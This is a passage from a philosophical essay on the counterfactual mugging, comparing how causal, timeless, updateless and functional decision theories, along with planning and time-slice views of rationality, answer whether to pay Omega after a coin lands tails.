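The refuser has explained why paying looks wrong after tails, but she also has to explain why being a payer looked right before the toss. She argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if acting on it would be irrational.

In Parfit's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a man called Moe keeps gold in a safe. A robber breaks in and threatens to shoot Moe's children unless he opens it. Moe realises that the robber will probably kill them all anyway, to stop them describing his car to the police, who are about 15 minutes away. So Moe takes a drug that makes people briefly irrational. He reels about the room, saying that he loves his children and inviting the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's only sensible choice is to leave. It was rational for Moe to take the drug, though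 nobody would defend what he says under its influence.

Gibbard and Harper took the same view of Newcomb's problem when they said that a predictor can make irrational people rich. Yudkowsky illustrates the causal theorists' position with a superintelligence that rewards people for believing the sky is green. The reward would give you a motive to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. The refuser thinks Omega's $10,000 likewise gives her a motive, before the toss, to become someone who pays, but doesn't make paying sensible once the coin has landed.

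Becoming such a person may be harder than it sounds. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who will give you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, and tricks such as having a hypnotist implant the intention.

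Most people would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million, but drinking doesn't earn the money. By the afternoon it has either arrived or not, and at midnight you already know that you will then have no reason to drink. If you plan to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink, and at most you intend to intend it. Kavka concluded that we can't form intentions at will. They are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so the million, which is only a reason for *having* the intention, doesn't produce it. He compared intentions with beliefs, which we can't adopt just because holding them would be useful.

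Before the toss, the agent in the mugging is in much the same position, except that she needs a conditional intention to pay if the coin lands tails. If Kavka is right, a TDT agent who foresees her own refusal can't form this intention by firmly telling herself that she will pay, and Omega will detect that she lacks it, as the scanner would.

Goldstein (2003), in *Examining boxing and toxin*, describes the player in Newcomb's problem as tormented for a similar reason. She wants to be a one-boxer by temperament, so that the opaque box is likely to be full, and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament so that she can take both. A perfect Omega would foresee even an unplanned change, so she could not hope to gain from one.

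### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Economists and philosophers studied such conflicts well before anyone wrote about Omega. Yudkowsky traces the idea of dynamically consistent choice to Robert Strotz in 1955 and the "sophisticated chooser" to Hammond in 1976. Edward McClennen later argued for a third approach, resolute choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the approaches with the story of Ulysses. A naive planner assumes he can follow any path through the decision tree, so a naive Ulysses would sail unbound, planning to go straight home, and end up staying on the Sirens' island. A sophisticated planner works backwards from what he expects to want later, so a sophisticated Ulysses would have himself tied to the mast. A resolute planner chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it at each later choice.

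Suppose an agent hears about Omega's game before the toss. For $500 she can buy an enforceable contract of the kind Nesov mentioned, under which she forfeits $1,000 to a third party if she refuses to pay on tails.

| Planner | Before the toss | On tails | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | plans to pay, buys nothing | refuses | $0 |
| Sophisticated | buys the contract | pays | $4,450 |
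| Resolute | plans to pay, buys nothing | pays | $4,950 |

The naive planner thinks she has secured an average of $4,950, but Omega foresees that she will refuse to pay. The sophisticated planner also foresees that she would refuse, so she buys a contract beforehand. After tails, paying costs her $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so her ordinary calculation favours paying. A TDT agent who understands herself will plan in this way. McClennen complains that sophisticated planners settle for second best, here by spending $500 on a contract that a resolute person does not need.

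It is hard to explain what a resolute agent is doing when she pays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that choosing against one's preferences for the sake of an old plan seems to defy the notion of a preference. If she values keeping to her plans, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and then she pays because she prefers to. But in the mugging as Nesov posed it, only the money counts. The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resoluteness may be thinking of later "choices" that the agent is not really free to make. If so, the resolute planner has bound herself in advance, and the refuser does not disagree with her.

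McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier instead hold that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves her concerns best, even where it does not pick the act that serves them best. Gauthier calls such a person a constrained maximiser. She keeps to a mutually beneficial arrangement even when she could gain by breaking it, provided she expects the others to keep to it, whereas a straightforward maximiser breaks it. On their view, someone who did well to adopt the plan of drinking the toxin is rationally required to drink it, so she can form the intention and collect the million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on this, and for readers who find drinking the toxin absurd, this requirement counts against the theory.

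This view supports paying Omega less securely than it supports drinking the toxin. It seems to extend to Omega because the way of deliberating that does best before the toss is one that pays. But someone who drinks the toxin already has the million, so even with a day of illness she is far better off than if she had never made the plan, while someone who pays Omega after tails is $100 worse off than if she had never made it. Whether she did well to adopt the plan depends on whether we judge it by its prospects or by how it turned out. A person could therefore drink the toxin on Gauthier's and McClennen's grounds and still refuse to pay Omega.

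Michael Bratman's account of planning offers even less support for paying. He holds that we should generally stick to our plans, and in particular avoid changes that we will regret by the time the plan is complete. This explains why someone saving for retirement should not keep making exceptions. But a person who keeps her $100 after tails has no later loss to regret.

Any appeal to resoluteness faces a further problem in Nesov's original story. The agent hears about the game only after the toss, so she has no plan to stick to. She could only stick to a plan that she *would* have made, and it takes a separate argument to show that she should.

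### Does rationality bind a person across time?

Talk of sticking to plans presupposes that rationality can require a person's choices at different times to fit together. The philosopher Brian Hedden denies this. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* calls a requirement synchronic if it tells you how things ought to be at one time, and diachronic if it tells you how they ought to be across time. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), Hedden defended the view that all the fundamental requirements of rationality are synchronic. A time-slice is a person as she is at a single moment. Podgorski (2016) quotes Hedden as saying that, when we assess rationality, one person's time-slices are related to each other much as the time-slices of different people are.

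Hedden would even replace updating, which connects earlier beliefs with later ones, with a rule about what to believe given one's current evidence. Either rule leaves the agent in the mugging sure of tails, since an honest Omega has just reported it. But the replacement does change the standing of her earlier preference for paying. That preference belonged to a time-slice before the toss, and the later time-slice, which knows more, has no more duty to carry it out than if it were a stranger's.

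The view is hard to accept because rational people do many things that take time. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a university degree, which requires you to choose a major and keep to it for several years. Podgorski defends a wholly diachronic account of rationality, centred on mental processes such as reasoning. A follower of Hedden can accept rules for such processes as long as the rules derive from requirements on single moments. Even if that reply fails, the examples do little to support paying Omega, because finishing a degree or a train of thought usually benefits the person who finishes it, whereas no later self gains anything from the payment.

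DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* uses the time-slice view to criticize arguments for ignoring what one has learned. He complains that people appeal to an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the present one, even when no such self existed. His examples come from other problems, including reasoning about one's own existence, but the complaint also applies to Nesov's case. The agent did exist before the toss, but she had never heard of the game and had no wishes about what her later self should do. DiGiovanni also suspects that people mistake intentions for commitments. If you could still decide otherwise when the time comes, you have not committed yourself, and you may not be getting the benefit you expect.

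### A TDT agent who can rewrite herself

An agent who can edit her own decision procedure can make a real commitment. Yudkowsky works through the case of a causal agent who can do this and expects to face Newcomb's problem. In advance, she prefers a procedure exactly like her own except for a clause that tells her to take only box B in that problem, just as she would welcome an unbreakable resolution to do so. If she first thinks about the problem with the boxes already in front of her, the clause can't help her, and she takes both. (He leaves open whether she might prefer some third procedure to either.)

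The same exercise gives a slightly different result for a TDT agent facing the mugging. She considers the clause "if Omega reports tails and asks for $100, pay".

| When she considers adding the clause | Causal agent | TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega makes its prediction | adds it | adds it |
| After the prediction, without knowing how the coin fell | leaves it out | adds it |
| After learning that the coin fell tails | leaves it out | leaves it out |

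The two theories differ in the middle row. Once Omega has made its prediction, the causal agent thinks the clause can only cost her $100. A TDT agent treats her decision to add it as the output of a computation that Omega has already worked out, so adding it still goes with a favourable prediction. As long as she gives heads a probability of one half, whether or not the coin has landed, the clause is worth $4,950 to her, and she would pay any smaller amount for it. That assumes she is sure to meet the game. If she puts the chance at one in a thousand, the clause is worth $4.95.

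Once a TDT agent knows the coin landed tails, a commitment to pay on that coin is worth −$100 to her. She therefore doesn't make it, though she still has good reason to commit to paying on later coins. So she may refuse Omega today and, on the same day, bind herself to pay it next week.

Two hypothetical TDT agents have the same values and beliefs. One rewrites herself on Monday and the other on Wednesday, each committing to pay in any counterfactual mugging that uses a coin whose result she does not yet know. On Tuesday both watch a coin land tails. On Thursday Omega appears, says it used that coin for its usual game, and asks each of them for $100. The Monday agent pays and the Wednesday agent refuses. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 to the first and nothing to the second.

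Advocates of paying find this arbitrary. Both agents faced the same game with the same coin, and before the toss, being a payer was worth the same to each. They differ only in the day they modified themselves, which seems irrelevant to what a rational person should do on Thursday. Self-modification of this kind also doesn't fix the original fault for coins the agent had already seen when she modified herself.

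The refuser replies that the date matters because of what each agent knew when she made her commitment. Suppose one homeowner takes out fire insurance on Monday and agrees to pay the premium at the end of the week. Another looks into insurance on Wednesday, knowing that her house did not burn down on Tuesday. Nobody thinks it arbitrary that the first owes a premium that includes Tuesday, while the second would be foolish to pay for that day's cover.

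The comparison is imperfect. An ordinary insurer demands a commitment in advance because it can't tell who would pay afterwards. Omega can tell, and it would have covered the second homeowner on Tuesday if she were the kind of person who pays on Wednesday. The refuser can accept all of this and still refuse, because her house had no cover on Tuesday and she knows that it did not burn.

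## The case for paying by choosing a policy in advance

The Monday agent and the Wednesday agent treat the same coin differently because a commitment takes effect only from the day someone makes it. An agent could avoid this dependence on dates by working out, whenever she had to act, which policy would have been best from the start, and then following it. She would pay Omega even if she had made no commitment and had never heard of the game before the toss.

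### Dai's algorithm

In August 2009, Wei Dai described such a procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it later became known as updateless decision theory. He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, with access to its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It chooses Y by considering what would follow if S returned each possible output on X.

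Any program that runs S on X as a step will get Y back. If a program instead runs a different routine that always gives the same output as S, then S's output logically determines what that program does too. TDT's logical node expresses the same idea. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S.

S starts with a list of programs that it cares about and a utility function over the ways in which they might run. For each possible output Y, it forms probabilities for how all the programs would run if it returned Y on X. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility:

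UDT: expected utility of Y = Σ U(E) · p(E, if S returns Y on X)

Here E is a complete history of how every program on the list runs. Dai leaves the probabilities to a component he calls "mathematical intuition", whose workings he lists as an open problem. TDT's formula conditions on K, everything the agent knows, but Dai's has no such term. The input X determines which of its outputs S is choosing, but it doesn't remove any program or history from the sum.

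Dai's first example is the counterfactual mugging, which he writes as a short computer program. With the coin sides used here (he swaps them), it looks like this:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and S("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(S, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The agent begins with $100. If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and deducts $100 if the answer is "pay". If it lands heads, the program instead computes Omega's prediction of what S would answer on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay".

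Suppose S receives the input "tails". If it returns "pay", the tails run ends with $0 and, assuming a perfect Omega, the heads run ends with $10,100. Each run has a weight of one half, so paying is worth $5,050. If S returns "refuse", both runs end with $100, so refusing is worth $100. S therefore pays, and the difference of $4,950 is the same one a TDT agent calculates before the toss.

Dai treats the weight of one half as part of the agent's preferences, which cover both runs of the program, rather than as a belief about how the coin fell. The refuser complains that the average gives her no reason to care about heads. Dai's agent needs no further reason, because its designer made it care about both runs. But the algorithm can't persuade someone who stopped caring about the heads branch when she heard "tails", because she can agree that Dai's agent reasons correctly from its preferences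 and still deny that she shares them.

### Learning without updating

Dai uses an urn holding five red and five white balls to answer the worry that an agent that never updates could never learn. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. The agent earns a logarithmic score, which is highest on average when it states the correct probability.

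The agent looks for the policy with the best average score over all 3,628,800 orders in which the balls could come out. That policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The agent begins at 1/2, moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, and to 3/8 if the second is red too. An agent who updates would state the same numbers.

The two agree, as in an ordinary decision tree, because each prediction affects only its own term in the sum. Dai notes that the agent can safely ignore any program that neither runs S on the current input nor otherwise depends on S's output for that input. In ordinary life, this shortcut has the same effect as updating. The agent can't use it in the mugging, because the heads run depends on what S returns on "tails".

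Dai credited Nesov with solving the mugging without updating. Nesov thought there was little new in the idea, which he described as ordinary maximising of expected value, applied to a whole strategy. Gary Drescher had also argued, in a 2006 book, for giving up a small sum for the sake of a larger one that he would have received if a random event had turned out differently.

Yudkowsky told Dai that he might have to accept the theory because of an argument much like the one that had led him to TDT. He already regarded paying as the reflectively consistent answer, and Dai had found a simple algorithm that pays. Yudkowsky therefore thought they might have to adopt Dai's algorithm unless someone found an even simpler one.

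But he found some of the consequences startling. In his example, if a coin lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of you wakes up in a red room and an enormous number wake up in green rooms. You find yourself in a red room. On one natural way of reasoning, this is overwhelming evidence for tails, because on heads you would almost certainly have seen green. Yet an updateless agent behaves as if the chance of tails were still one half.

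A bet shows why. Suppose that in every red room someone offers a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the coin fell tails. Because there is one buyer either way, the policy of buying gains 10 cents on tails and loses 90 cents on heads. It loses 40 cents on average, so the updateless agent declines, while someone who is nearly certain of tails buys the ticket. Yudkowsky wasn't sure how to interpret the updateless agent's behaviour in terms of belief. Anyone who thinks they should be nearly certain of tails in the red room has a reason to distrust the updateless theory, and that reason doesn't involve Omega.

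### Choosing the whole policy at once

Dai's original algorithm chooses the output for one input at a time. He soon found a game in which this fails. Two copies of an agent want the same things, but one sees the number 1 and the other sees the number 2. Each answers A or B, and they share $10 only if their answers differ.

The copy that sees 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on 1. That depends on S's separate output on 2. If the copy thinks the other is equally likely to answer A or B, each of its own answers has an expected value of $5. The copy that sees 2 is in the same position. If both break the tie by choosing the alphabetically first answer, both answer A and they get nothing.

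Dai's revised version, usually known as UDT1.1, compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. There are four mappings in this game:

| Answer on seeing 1 | Answer on seeing 2 | Shared winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies run the same search through the table and break ties the same way, so both choose the same mapping, say A on 1 and B on 2. After choosing the mapping, each copy looks up the answer for the number it has seen.

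One participant in the discussion defended the original version, pointing out that an agent with a suitable mathematical intuition could play this game correctly without the revision. Another replied that this explains nothing, because whoever supplied the intuition has put the right answers into it. The reply seems fair, since the revised version finds the answers by a stated procedure.

A comment under Dai's original post had already come close to the revision. It suggested that an agent should imagine its creator writing a table that lists the best output for every input the agent might receive, and then follow the entry for the input it has. The creator would write "pay" next to "tails", because that entry had the highest expected utility when she wrote the table. The original and revised versions agree in the mugging because Omega asks for an answer on only one input, so choosing an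 output is the same as choosing a policy.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a further version that searches for proofs. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches its policies for one that it can prove would lead to that outcome, and it adopts the first it finds. If we write the mugging as a program that returns the agent's average winnings, the outcomes are $4,950 and $0. The agent starts with $4,950, finds a proof that paying leads to it, and pays. The paper presents this procedure as a definition of choosing well, since no real machine could complete the search.

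They also argue more generally that an agent who chooses among policies never has to do worse than one who updates, because she can always choose the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation. The updating agent can't imitate her in return. The argument is correct if "worse" means lower expected utility as calculated before the observations. After tails, the agent who chose the better policy has $100 less than the one who updated, and the argument contains no reason to keep applying the earlier standard.

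### How functional decision theory treats observations

FDT keeps TDT's most distinctive step, surgery on a node that stands for the output of the agent's own computation. It differs in what it does with the agent's observations. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rules for CDT and FDT as follows:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is her graph of what depends on what, and x is what she has observed. E(V | …) is the expected value of her utility, V, and "argmax" picks out the act a that maximizes it. The rule for CDT conditions on x, so the agent discards every possibility that conflicts with it. The rule for FDT uses x only to name the node on which she performs surgery, which is how she treated the sight of the full transparent box.

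In the mugging, x is Omega's report of tails. An FDT agent performs the same surgery as a TDT agent but doesn't condition on the report, so heads keeps its probability of one half and she pays.

This result depends on P being the distribution she had before Omega spoke. In their general description of decision-making, Yudkowsky and Soares allow an agent's model of the world to be already updated on her observations. If she had updated P on the report of tails, she would refuse under FDT's rule. An FDT agent who pays must therefore keep an earlier set of probabilities for making decisions, and how early that set should be is a further question.

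As written, the FDT rule chooses a single act for the current observation, like Dai's original algorithm. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, which map observations to acts. They say this makes a difference in some problems with several agents, but not in the problems they discuss. It makes no difference in the mugging either.

Two of their arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes carry over to Omega's request. The first is that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had done so. Real commitments take foresight and often cost money, as the $500 contract did. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without the foresight or the expense, because she can work out after the toss what she would have committed to, even if she had never heard of the game before. Working this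 out gives her the plan that the resolute agent lacked in Nesov's story. The argument doesn't answer Kavka, who would accept that having the intention is beneficial and still deny that this is a reason to carry it out.

Their other argument is that true information should never make a rational agent worse off in expectation. A TDT agent violates this in the mugging. If Omega asks for her answer before revealing the coin flip, she will agree to pay and expects $4,950. If Omega reveals the result first, she will refuse, so she expects nothing. She would therefore pay nearly $4,950 for Omega to withhold the result until she has answered. An FDT agent gives the same answer either way, so she has no reason to pay for this. The refuser can reply that hearing "tails" doesn't harm the agent who hears it, because it saves her $100. The expected harm, like the $4,950 average, exists only from the viewpoint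 of an agent who hasn't yet heard the result.

### Two changes that have to come together

UDT and FDT differ from CDT both in what the agent intervenes on and in whether she conditions on what she has seen. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these two differences. A mechanised causal graph gives each ordinary variable a companion node that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. A decision's companion node is the agent's decision rule, which here amounts to her policy. The prediction concerns what she would do on a given observation, so an accurate prediction depends on this rule.

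An agent will act as she would have committed herself to act only if she chooses a rule instead of an act and stops conditioning on her observations. Neither change is enough by itself. In the mugging, an agent who stops conditioning but still chooses an act refuses, because her expected payoff from paying is $50 lower than from refusing, as found earlier. An agent who chooses a rule but conditions on tails also refuses, because her expected payoff from paying is $100 lower.

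MacDermott and colleagues divide decision theories into "updateful" ones, in which the agent chooses an act and conditions on what she observes, and "updateless" ones, in which she chooses a rule and does not condition on what she observes. They also distinguish three ways of working out what follows from a choice. An evidential agent conditions on the choice, a causal agent intervenes in a graph of physical causes, and a functional agent intervenes in a graph that includes logical connections between computations.

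| | Evidential | Causal | Functional | In the mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT | CDT | TDT (closest match) | refuses |
| Updateless | updateless EDT | updateless CDT | UDT, FDT | pays |

TDT's place in this table is an inference. MacDermott and colleagues call that position "updateful FDT" and know of no earlier version in the literature. An agent using updateful FDT takes both boxes when it can see that both are full, so the theory matches TDT exactly only if observations stay fixed during surgery. UDT is also hard to place. Dai intended it to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues group it with FDT because the two seem to rely on the same notion of dependence, and neither has a full formal definition.

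The table also qualifies the earlier finding that a causal agent who doesn't update still refuses to pay, which assumed that she was choosing an act. If she instead chooses her decision rule, and that rule was already in place and influenced Omega's prediction, she will pay. A physical rule can then serve the same function as TDT's logical node.

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show the limits of choosing a policy in advance. In one, a researcher threatens a wealthy trading program with a computer virus. Once released, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He can predict the program's behaviour from its source code, and he releases the virus only if he is confident that the program will pay. A causal agent would pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases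 it. An updateless causal agent adopts the policy of refusing, so he does not release it.

In the second version, the researcher makes his prediction from a stolen copy of the program's original code. The program can't physically affect that copy after the theft, so an updateless causal agent regards the prediction as settled and goes back to paying. An agent who recognises that the copy runs the same computation as she does will refuse, and the researcher will foresee this. The same problem could arise in the mugging if Omega had studied an old recording of you and your present decision rule had not influenced it. Choosing a policy would then not be enough. You would also need the logical connection that TDT introduced, and nobody yet has a satisfactory general theory of it.

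### A mugging without a mugger

Omega's offer can seem like an arbitrary reward for odd behaviour, which makes it easy to say that a predictor has merely decided to enrich irrational people. The hidden-card game in *Embedded Agency* is harder to dismiss in this way. Alice's opponent, Bob, has no interest in what kind of person she is. He wants only to estimate her card accurately. If he gives probability p that it is High, he loses p² dollars when it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars when it is High, so he does best by stating his honest estimate. Alice, as before, loses p² dollars in both cases. She has four policies, and his estimates follow from whichever she has:

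| Alice's policy | Loss on Low | Loss on High | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low, hide High | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Show both | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide Low, show High | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Hide both | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Under each of the first three policies, Bob can always tell which card she has. Only the last keeps it secret.

Once she has drawn Low, hiding the card costs her 25 cents. That loss corresponds to the $100 in the mugging, and the Low card corresponds to tails. In exchange, she would save 75 cents on a High card, but she knows her card is Low. Before the draw, the exchange is worth an average of ½ × 75 − ½ × 25, or 25 cents.

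When a TDT agent draws Low, she conditions on the card and shows it. Bob knows that she would, so when she draws High and hides it, he can infer what it is. She can't keep a secret from anyone who understands how she thinks. A UDT agent can, because she hides the card whether it is High or Low. However, as *Embedded Agency* points out, this works only where her earlier self could have foreseen the situation.

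Secrecy helps Alice here because her loss is the square of the estimate. If she lost p dollars instead of p², she would lose 50 cents on average under every policy, so showing a Low card would not raise her average loss. The example therefore doesn't prove that hiding is always wise, but it does show that updating can lose money even without an eccentric predictor, because what a person would reveal in one situation affects what others can infer from her silence in another.

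### Meacham's route to the same answer

The philosopher Christopher Meacham arrived at a policy-based theory from a different starting point. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), he examines agents who can bind themselves to future acts, and argues mainly against an excuse for the failures of agents who can't. He had already rejected that excuse in a draft dated 20 May 2009, nearly three months before Dai published his algorithm.

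The excuse comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne's discussion of a case called Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster so that he finishes within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in Eden, which lowers her utility by 10. Whatever she does with the other pieces, accepting each one makes her better off, because a single piece never changes whether she accepts infinitely many. So she accepts them all, gains 1, loses 10, and ends up 9 worse off than if she had eaten nothing.

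If Eve could have bound herself, she would have settled on a large finite number of pieces and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that she merely lacks a useful ability and that her reasoning isn't at fault. Meacham calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle: if a theory gives counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He argues that we should reject this principle.

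Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, uses a "comprehensive strategy", a function that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. The agent follows the strategy that is best from an initial standpoint, doing whatever it assigns to her present problem. The strategy covers even problems she has never thought about, including a game she first hears of after the toss. Soares and Fallenstein describe Meacham's procedure as similar to Dai's. The theory has evidential and causal versions but no logical node, so it belongs with updateless EDT and updateless CDT in the table above. It therefore recommends paying Omega in the standard case, and its causal version shares the weakness that the stolen source code exposed.

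A supporter of TDT who relies on the Binding Principle gives up the main complaint against CDT that made TDT attractive. A TDT agent who can bind herself before the toss does so and expects $4,950, so one could blame her later refusal to pay on her lack of a chance to bind herself. But the same defence would also excuse a causal agent who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since she would have bound herself to take one box if she had had the chance before Omega's prediction.

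## The case for paying while still updating

A TDT agent who has heard "tails" values paying at −$100, because she gives heads no probability and counts only the money she ends up with. Some people who want her to pay have tried to keep updating and change other parts of her calculation. They argue that she shouldn't be so sure of tails, that she should also consider money on heads or in later rounds, or that her causal graph leaves something out.

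### If Omega predicts by simulating you

Omega might run a detailed simulation of you to find out what you would do on tails. In the simulation, a simulated Omega reports tails and asks for $100. If the simulation is good enough, the simulated person has the same thoughts as you, and you can't tell which of the two you are. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* used this to defend paying, arguing that the simulated person is being offered an excellent deal and that you may be that person.

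Suppose Omega simulates you only when the coin lands heads, since only then does it need a prediction. Somebody hears "tails" either way, the real you on tails and the simulated you on heads, so you give each possibility a probability of one half. If you are real, paying costs you $100. If you are simulated, paying gets the real person $10,000. Provided you care about her money as if it were your own, paying is worth

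½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

You reach this figure by updating correctly, and it is the same as before the toss. Hearing "tails" gives you no evidence about the coin, because you would have heard it on heads too. Paying is worthwhile even if the chance that Omega simulates people is only just over 1 per cent.

Causal agents can also use the argument, because a simulated person's answer causes Omega to pay. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent with an even chance of being the simulation expects $499,500 more from taking one box than from taking both.

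*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) points out that the argument conflicts with the puzzle's premise that Omega is honest, since the simulated person hears "tails" when the coin fell heads. If Omega never lies, even to simulations, then hearing "tails" is again conclusive evidence that the coin fell tails. Omega could honestly say "either the coin fell tails or I am simulating you", but that would change Nesov's puzzle.

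What the simulated person wants also matters. She gains nothing by paying, and Omega will probably switch her off once she has answered. One participant in a forum discussion replied that looking after yourself should mean looking after everyone with your identity, including simulations. Another answered that he identified with his own physical continuity and would not want to be destroyed and then simulated, even if the copy were exact.

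Omega can exploit this. In an example from the same 2023 post, you want as many paperclips as possible, and Omega simulates a version of you that wants staplers. Omega still learns what your way of reasoning leads to, but neither you nor the simulated version cares about helping the other. The post regards this as mainly a problem for causal agents. Omega might also save effort by running a rough simulation, which could give a different answer from yours.

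### How many of you are there?

The even split between the real and the simulated you assumed that Omega runs one simulation. A forum participant proposed a game in which it runs two. On tails, Omega asks for $101, and on heads it gives $100 to anyone it predicts would have paid. Judged in advance, being a payer is a slightly bad bet:

½ × (−101) + ½ × 100 = −0.50

But two simulated people now hear "tails" on heads, and one real person hears it on tails. If you think you are equally likely to be any of the three, paying looks very good:

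⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 101 = 33

You would therefore pay. If you played the game often, you would lose an average of 50 cents a round, even though you would expect to gain each time you were asked.

The participant defending the simulation argument replied that two simulations can't each have the power to make Omega hand over the same $100. This is right if each simulation gets credit only for its own effect. If Omega consults one of the two at random, each simulated answer determines the prize half the time and so is worth $50. The expected value of paying is then ⅔ × 50 − ⅓ × 101, a loss of about 33 cents.

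A TDT agent can't use this repair, because she evaluates her answer as the output of a computation that both simulations share. She needs a different probability. The choice is the one philosophers know from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a fair coin decides whether someone with induced amnesia wakes once or twice, and she has to say on waking how the coin probably fell. "Thirders" give more weight to the outcome with more awakenings, while "halfers" stay at one half. In the two-simulation game, the value of paying depends on both the probability and the decision theory:

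| | TDT: her answer moves both simulations | CDT: her answer moves one |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding (⅔ chance of being simulated) | +$33.00 | −$0.33 |
| Halfing (½ chance of being simulated) | −$0.50 | −$25.50 |

A TDT agent must be a halfer to get the right answer here. A causal agent refuses to pay on either view, but halfing makes her too cautious. If the prize were $150, being a payer would be worth $24.50 in advance, but a causal halfer would value paying at −$13. *Disentangling four motivations* reports a similar pattern. It mentions Dutch books against evidential agents who count selves roughly as thirders do and against causal agents who count them roughly as halfers do. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss.

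The causal thirder has the best-developed version of the argument. Cooper and colleagues build on a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein for problems in which nothing depends on the agent's policy except through exact copies of her. In such problems, a causal thirder can always settle on the policy that is best in advance, but she may also be able to settle on a worse one. Suppose Omega pays the $100 only if both simulations hand over the money. If she expects her other copies to pay, her own payment secures the whole prize and is again worth $33, so she pays. If she expects them to refuse, she refuses, which is the better of the two policies in advance.

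### Prediction without a simulation

Omega may not need to simulate anyone. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested that Omega might predict your choice just by checking which decision theory you follow. In that case no simulated agent is told that the coin landed tails, so a TDT agent who knows how Omega works is again certain that it did, and she refuses to pay. Her answer changes even though Omega's predictions and payments are exactly the same.

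Another forum example makes this dependence look stranger. Omega predicts without simulating you, but whenever its coin lands heads, your friend Bill runs a simulation of you in which you hear "tails" and have to answer. Bill has no money, and Omega ignores him. A causal agent refuses to pay, because paying costs her $100 if she is real and achieves nothing if she is Bill's simulation. For a TDT agent, though, Bill's simulation brings the probability of heads back to one half, and her computation still determines Omega's prediction. Paying is worth $4,950 to her, so she pays because of Bill, who has no influence on anyone's money.

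One way to avoid this is to think you might be the prediction itself, whether or not it involves a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether you should think you might be something may depend only on how that thing behaves, and an accurate prediction always matches what you do. They show that such beliefs can make a causal agent's choices compatible with the policy that would be best to adopt in advance, in a wide range of problems, including some with no literal copies of the agent.

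The beliefs can be odd. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, under a drug that stops her remembering the first time. Dorothea thinks that if she stays silent with probability p, Theodora will stay silent each time with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora behaves exactly as she would if, at each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore model her twin as running six simulations in all, even though nobody in the story has simulated anyone. A thirder in Dorothea's position then assigns only a 1 in 7 probability to being the real Dorothea.

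Cooper and colleagues looked for reasonable beliefs that would align a causal agent with the policy that is best in advance. Their result therefore gives you little reason to pay if you weren't already inclined to, since you could fairly ask why you should hold those beliefs. Their methods also require others' behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. Where it jumps, they show that in some cases no reasonable theory of such beliefs can align the two. Jumps arise easily in these puzzles. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin, so even a tiny amount of randomness can lose the agent the million.

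### Caring about what happens on heads

An agent can also be certain that the coin fell tails and still care what happens on heads. This requires a different utility function. So far, her utility has been the money she ends up with in the branch she is in. Suppose instead that it is

u = (money on tails) + w × (money on heads)

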